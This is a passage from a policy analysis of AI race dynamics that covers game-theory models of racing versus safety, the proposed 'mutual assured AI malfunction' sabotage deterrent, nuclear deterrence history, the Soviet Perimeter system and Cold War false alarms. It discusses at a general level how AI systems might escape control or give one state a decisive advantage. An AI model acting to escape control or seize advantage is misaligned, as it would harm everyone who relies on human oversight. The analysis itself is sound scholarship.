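It also leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. Some people felt this way in the Cold War, to judge from the slogan "Better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in an AI race might similarly accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

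### When safety research backfires

Teams in that model choose their precautions once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study states that can also wait and learn how to make a technology safer before deploying it. They find that safety research can backfire. If a technology is so dangerous that states hold back, making it somewhat safer may lead them to deploy it sooner. Economists call this *risk compensation*, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster because he is wearing a seat belt.

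Suppose a state uses a weak AI system with a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and would switch to a stronger system if that system's risk fell below 20 percent. If researchers cut the stronger system's risk from 30 percent to 15, the state switches and everyone's risk triples. If they had cut it to 3 percent, the switch would have made everyone safer. Partial success in safety research can therefore do harm if governments treat it as permission to go ahead, but this finding is not an argument against the research.

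Stafford and colleagues also question the idea that a close race is the most dangerous kind. When two states are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is far behind, the weaker one does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. But if they are very hostile and the weaker one is fairly close, it will use a risky version, and the shared danger would fall if it caught up. American controls on chip sales may therefore hold China in the most dangerous position, where it has a chance of winning but only by taking risks.

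### RAND's two games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose once between a normal program and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One of them is certain to reach AGI, and the first to do so gets a benefit A while the other gets a smaller benefit B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls below one half, to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

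If its rival holds back, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If its rival is already accelerating, it loses c in any case, so it always does better to join in. If the gain is larger than c, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does, although both would be better off holding back. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which two RAND mathematicians devised in 1950. If c is larger, the countries are in a *coordination game*. Neither would break an agreement to hold back, but if both are accelerating, neither will stop alone.

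The table works this out for A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, which makes the gain from accelerating alone 24.

| Country's choice | Rival's choice | Country's payoff if c = 10 | Country's payoff if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Holds back | 74 | 44 |
| Holds back | Accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 20 |

Even with c at 40, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to do the same (24 divided by 40). A mistaken belief about the rival can therefore start a race that is in neither country's interest.

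The advice to join a race that has already begun assumes that two accelerated programs are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge making this assumption, but it is doubtful. If a second accelerated program made a disaster much more likely, a country might do better to let its rival go ahead alone.

In a longer version of the game, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint is then easier to sustain, because a country that cheats can expect its rival to accelerate from then on. But this works only if the rival can detect the cheating and enough rounds remain for the punishment to hurt. Restraint would probably get harder as AGI seemed closer, which is when it would matter most.

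### Newer models and one experiment

The results of such models depend heavily on whether disaster counts as a loss. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is its own capability minus its rival's, multiplied by the strength of the rivalry. Alignment work slows a country down, so both countries do the bare minimum. This result is almost inevitable because the formula subtracts nothing when a country's AI escapes control. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models games between the United States and China in which risks build up over time, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

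Companies face a similar choice. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, which makes catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

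*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines Dario Amodei's call for slower development. In its model, two firms continuously choose their speed, from a complete stop to the maximum, and the danger depends on how far the leading system is ahead of what is known about safety. Firms can keep to a moderate pace more easily if the danger is greater, if they care more about the future, or if safety research moves faster. But even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can, both firms may end up racing.

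There is very little evidence on whether people behave as these models predict. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on role-playing games in which cooperation proved difficult and states usually pursued the race through their companies. Players know that nothing real is at stake, so the games are weak evidence of how governments would behave.

A controlled experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, comes closer to testing this. They analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs as rival companies. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after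 each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But unsafe choices raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

In the 90 percent group, many people chose unsafe development even though two players who always chose it could expect about 7 points each, compared with about 59 each for two who always chose safe development.

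Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that people who took more risk in a separate task would also take more in the race. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent did. For a player who had just played safe in a level race, the odds of an unsafe choice rose by more than 80 percent. Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

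The researchers found these patterns after the fact, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Reckless players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment also does not show how people behave when a mistake would harm everyone.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the danger of AI as a reason to race. In 2024 he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that a country two years ahead, unlike one only two weeks ahead, could spend six months of its lead on alignment just when AI systems were starting to improve themselves, and still finish first. He expected Washington to use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

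The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows the leader a safety level of only 0.4, while a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety. But teams in the model receive their capability at the start, whereas a real country has to race to get its lead, and its rival can see it racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that this makes the rival more likely to race too. They also think advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain, since spies, for example, might soon steal the advance.

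In the model, what matters is a company's lead over its nearest competitor, whatever that competitor's nationality. OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to each other than to any Chinese company. If one of them stopped for six months to work on alignment, it would fall behind the other long before it fell behind a Chinese company. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore holds only if the American companies slow down together or a government can make them do so.

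Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing undermines itself. If governments know that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the leader builds it. Without such an advantage, there is much less reason to race. They conclude that the United States and China face a problem of trust, much like the one in RAND's coordination game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

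Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. They were replying to Aschenbrenner, who feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. His plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without a Chinese attack, and then to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. It also requires a government that wants to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues judge that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment while it pursues dominance.

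### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues call defeat, war and loss of control the triple risk of an AI race. They expect racing to make loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for alignment work and draws money and people away from it. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and discourages rivals from cooperating on safety. Developers will also disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide for everyone, which is called the *unilateralist's curse*. If five developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one will release it is 41 percent.

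Whether the added danger is worth accepting depends partly on enmity. Suppose a country could raise its chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent by racing against a rival that holds back and would build its AI safely. With the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues and an enmity of 0.5, racing would be worth it if the country's own AI, should it come first, had less than about a 19 percent chance of causing a disaster. The limit is about 4 percent at an enmity of 0.1 and about 38 percent at an enmity of 1. Two officials who agree about the technology could therefore disagree about racing because one fears China more.

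The case for holding back is weaker if the rival keeps going. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but an American slowdown would still give Chinese companies time to catch up. Rendall and colleagues also want countries to share solutions to alignment, since no state gains if a rival loses control. Sharing is sensible if the solutions work well, but solutions that work only partly could produce the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe.

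The danger of war is the hardest to judge. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make it unclear who is stronger and to speed up the automation of weapons, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centers. However, Rendall and colleagues also note that many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking another nuclear power over computers that have done no visible harm. This disbelief makes an attack less likely, but it also makes leaders careless about losing control.

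That could change quickly if one side saw clear signs that the other's systems were improving themselves. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn this fear into a deterrent by having each state threaten to sabotage any project that comes too close to such an advantage.

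## Can the threat of retaliation keep an AI race stable?

Deterrence means discouraging an action by making it look likely to fail or to bring more harm than gain. In the nuclear arms race, it rested on retaliation, because a country that attacked could expect a nuclear attack in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on the threat of sabotage instead, which is much less certain to keep the peace.

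### How surviving missiles prevent an attack

Suppose a country has 1,000 nuclear missiles and an enemy destroys 95 percent of them in a surprise attack. This would be an overwhelming success in an ordinary war, but the victim still has 50 missiles and, if each carries one warhead, can strike 50 cities. Hardly any war aim is worth 50 cities, so the enemy has a strong reason not to attack. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), both countries have this reason not to attack each other.

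The two forces don't have to be equal. In the 1960s, analysts working for US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million Soviet people and destroy 59 percent of Soviet industry. By their figures, doubling the arsenal from 400 warheads to 800 would raise industrial damage only from 76 to 77 percent.

An attacker that wants to escape retaliation altogether has to be almost perfect. If it has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each of the 1,000 missiles, and its failures are independent, there is still a 63 percent chance that at least one survives. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each one.

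Deterrence by retaliation depends on three conditions. Enough of the victim's forces must survive the attack and still receive orders. The victim must know who attacked, or it can't aim its reply. The attacker must know the consequences beforehand, or the threat can't restrain it. Nuclear missiles meet these conditions well. Submarines are hard to find, satellites and radar can trace a large attack to its source, and everyone has known since Hiroshima what the weapons do. Wildeford and Delaney add, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that owning a missile is clearly different from launching it, and that warheads do not escape their owners' control and launch themselves.

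Mutual assured destruction (MAD) does not prevent crises. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Stanford political scientist James Fearon compares a war before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the other even if it cares less about the dispute. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker country can win if it cares more.

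### The four years when only one side had the bomb

While the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, from 1945 to 1949, some people wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any potential enemy's ability to make atomic weapons before the danger grew. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. The argument continued after the first Soviet test, until September 1950, when President Truman publicly rejected preventive war and called it a weapon of dictators.

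Preventive war was also less practical than it sounded. In mid-1948 the United States had about 50 bombs, none of them assembled, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. An American military committee concluded in May 1949 that the planned atomic offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself force a surrender. The monopoly was not much use for coercion either, since it did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin for almost a year.

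A bid for superintelligence would resemble the years of nuclear monopoly more than the later years of MAD, because the fear is that one country will soon have something the other cannot counter. But in the 1940s the country with the bomb considered attacking the one without it, whereas in an AI race the country that is behind would threaten the leader, before any monopoly existed.

The Allied attacks on a Norwegian factory during the Second World War are a closer parallel. The factory, at Vemork, made heavy water, which German scientists needed for their reactor design. Norwegian commandos destroyed the equipment in February 1943, but the Germans had it working again within months. American bombers attacked the factory in November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water to Germany. The Allies had to strike three times, even though the German project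 was far from producing a bomb. They were already at war with Germany, so the attacks did not risk starting a war.

### What a decisive strategic advantage would be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. Wildeford and Delaney's practical test for it is whether even nuclear-armed opponents would be unable to put up significant resistance. By that test, the United States did not have a decisive advantage over the Soviet Union in 1948, although it was the only country with the bomb.

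Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect the advantage to come from speed of invention more than from any single weapon. A state with vastly better AI scientists and engineers might produce a missile defence, then new drones, then cyberweapons, each before its rivals could counter the last. Rivals would have to trust it not to use them, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia, for example, would take an American promise seriously. Oscar Delaney, in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, writes that China's leaders might fear that the Communist Party would lose power entirely or that China would no longer be a great power.

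Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would get so far ahead. AI may keep improving gradually, with China staying about six months behind, as it was when they wrote in 2025. China could probably steal an American model, since a trained model is a set of files. A country that protected its nuclear forces well enough could also still retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of months could become enormous once AI systems did the research themselves. They cite Sam Altman, who has imagined doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the old rate. If such a speed-up is possible, this answers the point about the six-month lag, but not the point about theft, because a country that can copy its rival's model every few months will stay close however fast the rival moves.

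### The proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They expect a great power to sabotage any AI project that it sees as a threat to its survival. The project might succeed and give its owner a monopoly on power, or its makers might lose control of it. Their clearest example of a trigger is an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

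Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating steps that a worried state could take. The first is espionage, to find out what the rival is building and where. The second is covert sabotage, in which bribed or blackmailed insiders tamper with a model, or hackers quietly spoil its training. If that fails, the state can openly attack the computers that run a data center's cooling or its power supply. The next step is missile strikes on the data centers themselves, and the last is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The early steps give the rival a chance to back down.

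Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat will deter governments because large AI projects are easy to damage. The data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that expects to lose its investment has less reason to make it. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to discuss their thresholds, accept inspections and build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.

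Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles mutual assured destruction (MAD) in name, but the two threats work differently. A country that retaliates after a nuclear attack punishes the attacker but cannot undo the damage, while a country that sabotages a rival's AI project makes the project itself fail. Strategists call the first method *deterrence by punishment* and the second *deterrence by denial*. A bank relies on both when it counts on prison sentences and a strong vault to deter robbers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that American action against Iran's nuclear program is a better comparison for their proposal.

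### Would anyone recognise the threshold in time?

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but companies automate AI research gradually. If AI systems do 30 percent of a company's research one year and 60 percent the next, no particular day is the obvious time to attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" because a country can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify a response.

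In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis examines the threshold that Hendrycks proposed, fully automated AI research. The paper was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop work on superintelligence. Abecassis thinks this threshold is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that crossing it might lead to a decisive advantage before a rival noticed. Forbidding the abilities that come just before it doesn't help much, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is also better at AI research, and its developers can't predict exactly how good it will be.

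Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which is long enough to act. They also argue that a threat can work without being precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid.

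This is a good example of useful vagueness, but it also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar warning in the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American project with a cyberattack. If the warning protects power stations, it may also protect the data centers they supply.

Spies would probably make mistakes even if both governments agreed on the threshold. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival has started an intelligence recursion, and that an intelligence agency would detect a real one 90 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was none. When the agency raises the alarm, the chance that it is right is only about 32 percent. If a government attacked after every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit a project that had not crossed the threshold. In 1949,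 according to the Modern War Institute essay, some senior Americans refused to believe in the Soviet bomb even though they had radioactive samples from it.

Jason Ross Arnold raises this difficulty in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, and adds that a sudden advance could catch a rival off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this would be true of any race to superintelligence. They see inspections as the remedy, and expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but can get them only if its rival already believes the threat. He suggests that the state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, though he thinks this would be unprecedented and that the rival would see it as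 blackmail.

Rivals in AI may also have less time to adapt than the nuclear powers did. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, points out in the Perry World House volume that the superpowers had years to develop ideas such as MAD, talk to each other's officers and set up ways of avoiding accidents. In AI, he writes, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months.

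### Would sabotage stop a project?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined country. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they could go back to an earlier saved version if hackers damaged it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. An attack on AI chips would have to reach many kinds of hardware in many buildings, and the operators could limit the damage by switching off the power. In role-playing exercises that Abecassis took part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but this only slowed them down. As he says, the sample is small, and the exercises show what players imagined rather than what hackers can do.

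Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter a country even if the sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a country which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may prefer to continue and risk sabotage.

A simple calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a country, giving up is worth 0, and the country loses 10 in wasted investment if a rival stops its project. Going ahead is then worth the risk unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 91 percent. If the rival also attacks other targets when it stops the project, raising the loss to 100, the country should give up when that chance is above 50 percent. The threat is therefore much stronger if it includes punishment, as Abecassis expects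 it would. But it is also more dangerous, because the two countries would then be close to an ordinary war.

The calculation leaves out what happens if the rival wins the race. A country that expected to be conquered or destroyed in that case would accept even worse odds. But leaders who dislike risk might give up sooner than calculated.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a country that refuses to stop. That country would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose safer methods than full automation to avoid provoking an attack. If it protected its project heavily and refused all talks, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This last argument is the weakest, because a country that fears sabotage will protect its data centers even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone. As in any security dilemma, a rival could easily mistake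 precautions for aggression.

### Attacking a country that has nuclear weapons

The United States and Iran are very unequal, but the United States and China can each destroy the other's cities. In a chapter for Perry World House, Mueller points out that the American AI industry is so large that crippling it would take far more than a few missile strikes, and that American sensors would show where the missiles came from. The risk of nuclear war should discourage such an attack. A small or subtle attack would be easier to deny and therefore safer for the attacker, but it would probably do less harm and so be less likely to work.

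Wildeford and Delaney also say that MAIM lacks attribution, since AI could help an attacker imitate another country's hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja say this misses the point, because sabotage can stop a project whoever carries it out. They are right that denial doesn't require a known attacker. But uncertainty about the culprit could start a war, because the victim may blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary software failure for an attack, and then retaliate.

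Many analysts think that neither government would go so far. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over data centers, citing among other sources Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, who studied preventive attacks over AI for RAND. Burdette also wrote an essay with Mueller and others on six ways AI could cause a major war "and Why It Probably Won't". Wildeford and Delaney add that governments regard training a model as legitimate and bombing a data center as an outrage. MAIM could work only if governments came to see training an advanced model as something close to an act of war.

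Hendrycks and Khoja expect this change. They say that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930, and that attitudes will change once officials understand the stakes. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, but Hendrycks and Khoja see trying to dominate the world as the coercive act and sabotage as self-defence. A government will probably accept that reasoning more readily when the sabotaged project is its rival's than when it is its own.

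The threat of sabotage is also not always mutual. Russia has little chance of reaching superintelligence first, so it has no leading project that others could sabotage in return. But it has missiles and hackers, and reason to fear both leading countries. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

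### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

The fear behind MAIM is strongest if superintelligence could make nuclear retaliation impossible. The superintelligence's owner would have to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons in one attack, or stop all that survived. Fearon considers both very unlikely.

To disarm an opponent, a country would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. The calculation about 1,000 missiles assumes that the attacker knows its odds of success. Fearon argues that even a superintelligent planner would not know them, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. The defender can make the attack harder by using decoys and by deciding some of its movements with private coin tosses, which even a superintelligent attacker could not predict.

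Fearon notes that nuclear forces already keep many of their systems off outside networks and could isolate them more strictly, which makes a cyberattack harder than it looks. Even if an attack disabled communications, they would eventually recover, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

Missile defence has a similar difficulty, because the defender has to be nearly perfect. An opponent could add decoys or use missiles that change course at random. If that failed, it could smuggle bombs into the country the way criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon imagines someone replying that AI would detect all the smuggling too, and answers, "That would really be something." He compares such arguments to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go along. If AI can do anything at all, he says, racing for it makes little sense,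 because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

He also doubts that great wealth from AI would let a country conquer a nuclear power. North Korea has 7 percent of the United States' population and a tiny economy, but the United States can't safely invade it. Erica Lonergan, in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), likewise sees a good deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence, and cites Hendrycks and colleagues' argument as an example.

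Rendall and colleagues are less reassured. They write that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable, and compare people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm them to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Nobody can refute this comparison, but it doesn't help a government choose a defence. They also reply, more usefully, that leaders who wrongly believe their missiles are vulnerable may still fire early in a crisis.

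Fearon agrees that this could happen, and some of his countermeasures would make it worse. A bomb hidden in a foreign port is very dangerous in peacetime, and nobody can recall a missile that needs no contact after launch. The countermeasures also take time, so if AI progress were very fast, a country's deterrent might be weak for a year or two, even if the country could repair it later.

AI might help to hide land-based launchers as well as submarines. The Modern War Institute essay describes how AI could insert false pictures into a satellite feed, so that an attacker would not know which launchers were real. This could make a first strike less tempting. But the same techniques could produce a convincing imitation of someone in the chain of command, and a country can't be sure of retaliating if it doesn't trust its own orders.

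### Can a race with one winner end in a stalemate?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argued for MAIM in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, writing that the pursuit of nuclear monopoly "eventually gave way to the stability of MAD". That happened because the Soviet Union caught up, not through sabotage. The equivalent for AI would be two countries that each had superintelligence, whereas MAIM is supposed to stop either from getting it.

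A nuclear stalemate could last because both sides already had the weapons and neither gained by using them. Rendall and colleagues write that at most one party could win a race to superintelligence. If they are right, the race could still be won after a pause began, so each country would have to keep watching for a secret attempt. The pause would also get harder to maintain as chips and methods improved, because a smaller project, which is easier to hide, could then build superintelligence. Despite the comparison with MAD, Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can set up a system that they can check more reliably.

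If Fearon is right, however, the race may not have a single winner. A country that came second would still have its nuclear weapons and could refuse the first country's demands on anything vital, so it would have much less reason to bomb a rival's data centers. Whether a government would bomb them therefore depends a lot on how confident it is that its own missiles would survive an attack, and protecting the missiles better could increase that confidence.

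In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks on it. In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack means to absorb it before responding. Sabotage would do less harm to a country with spare AI capacity in many places, so its rivals would have less to gain by attempting it.

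This advice conflicts with MAIM, which works only if the leading projects stay vulnerable. Both positions have a Cold War precedent, since the superpowers protected their missiles but left their cities exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues in effect treat a data center like a city, left exposed so that its owner has a reason to behave well, while Frelinger and Mueller treat it more like a missile submarine, which is built to survive an attack. Resilience does little to calm a rival who fears what the data center will produce, so Mazarr combines it with mutual restraint and assurances in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Chinese and American leaders would both need some reason to believe those assurances.

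## What happens when machines take over military decisions?

A threat to retaliate deters only if someone can still give the order after an attack. Missiles cut the time for giving it from hours to minutes, so both superpowers built machines to speed up the process. As far as anyone outside Russia can tell, people have kept the final decision, and on at least three occasions they were right to distrust what the machines showed them. Armed forces are now adding AI that interprets information and suggests responses, which makes it harder to tell whether people are still making the decisions.

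### Why missiles left so little time

A missile takes half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, or perhaps 10 to 15 minutes if a submarine fires it from near the coast. The leader of the target country has only part of this time to decide how to respond. Satellites must first detect the heat of the rocket engines, officers must judge whether the signal is real, and someone must get the leader on the phone. An order to retaliate then takes several minutes to reach the crews and be carried out. In his memoirs, Ronald Reagan complained that a president would have six minutes to decide what to do about a blip on a radar screen.

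The time pressure comes from *launch on warning*, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. An enemy knows where the silos are, so a government that waits may lose the missiles in them, and perhaps its capital too. By the early 1980s both superpowers could launch on warning. They could have done without it, because a government that relied on its submarines could wait to see whether any warheads exploded.

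Once a government plans to launch on warning, each minute spent checking a report makes the plan less likely to work. Lem's Creve had the same problem in mind when he wrote that people delay the response.

### SAGE and the division of labour

The American SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) system, which Lem borrowed from for his story, defended against bombers. The Air Force opened more than twenty SAGE centers, each with a pair of enormous computers so that one could take over if the other failed. The computer showed aircraft as moving tracks on a screen. An operator pointed a light gun at a track to select it, and officers decided whether the aircraft was hostile and what to send against it.

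The computer then worked out the course. It could send steering signals straight to a fighter's autopilot, so the pilot had little to do until the final attack. It could also guide the Bomarc, an unmanned anti-aircraft missile that could carry a nuclear warhead.

SAGE was accurately called "semi-automatic" because officers made judgements and the machine did the arithmetic. A bomber's long flight left time for both. By the early 1960s, when the system was complete, the Soviet Union was building missiles that SAGE could not stop.

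### What is known about the Dead Hand

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared they would die before they could order retaliation, because new American missiles in West Germany would be able to reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. Soviet engineers designed the Perimeter system, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", to get a retaliation order through even if the leaders were killed first.

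Perimeter's existence and its main component, the command missile, are well documented. Command missiles carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcast launch orders to other missiles as they fly over the country. In a test in November 1984, a command missile transmitted the order that launched an intercontinental missile from Kazakhstan. The system went on duty in 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was working.

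Sources disagree about how much of the decision Perimeter would make by itself. The fullest account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system and was a source for the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. By this account, leaders switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, shaking ground and radiation, while other equipment checks whether the General Staff can still communicate. If there have been explosions and the General Staff is silent, authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker, who can launch the command missiles. Hoffman writes that the designers considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. But some former Soviet officials told American interviewers in the early 1990s that the system could fire without a human decision. Russia has not published documents that would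 settle the dispute, and outsiders know even less about the present version.

Yarynich thought that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who had switched it on could wait out a doubtful warning, because retaliation would follow even if he died. Automation can therefore give leaders time as well as take it away. But this argument depends on sensors that never mistake something else for a nuclear attack. Perimeter also could not deter an American attack, because the Soviet Union kept it secret, a mistake that the film *Dr. Strangelove* had satirized twenty years earlier.

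Rendall and colleagues see the Dead Hand as a precedent for automated launch decisions, which they suggest might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Strong states may be interested too. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider its own AI-based system, arguing that new weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond.

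### Three false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning center in Cheyenne Mountain, the Pentagon and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a realistic exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, learned that none had detected a launch, and called off the alarm after about six minutes.

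In the early hours of 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense, the Pentagon's screens showed something different, and the sensors had detected nothing. The cause was a faulty 46-cent computer chip. The warning center tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. The false alarm recurred three days later.

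Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he heard that it was a false alarm. Gates dates the call to November 1979, but the false alarm that month came in daylight, so he was probably describing the one in June 1980.

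Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew the system had faults. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only later in their flight, found nothing. The satellites' sensors had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket flames.

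Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors would probably have waited for radar confirmation, so popular accounts may exaggerate how close the world came to war. Still, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the leaders who would have received his report feared an American attack.

In each case, people had information that didn't come from the faulty equipment. The Americans could ask the radar stations, and Petrov had an idea of what a real attack would look like. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000, never misses a real attack, and the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is one in a million. An alarm is then about 1,000 times more likely to be false than real. If a second, unrelated set of sensors with the same error rate also reports an attack, the odds are even. The same alarm is much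 harder to dismiss when tension is high. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 1,000 each night, the first alarm alone is as likely to be real as false.

### Wiener, Samuel and the machine that wins on points

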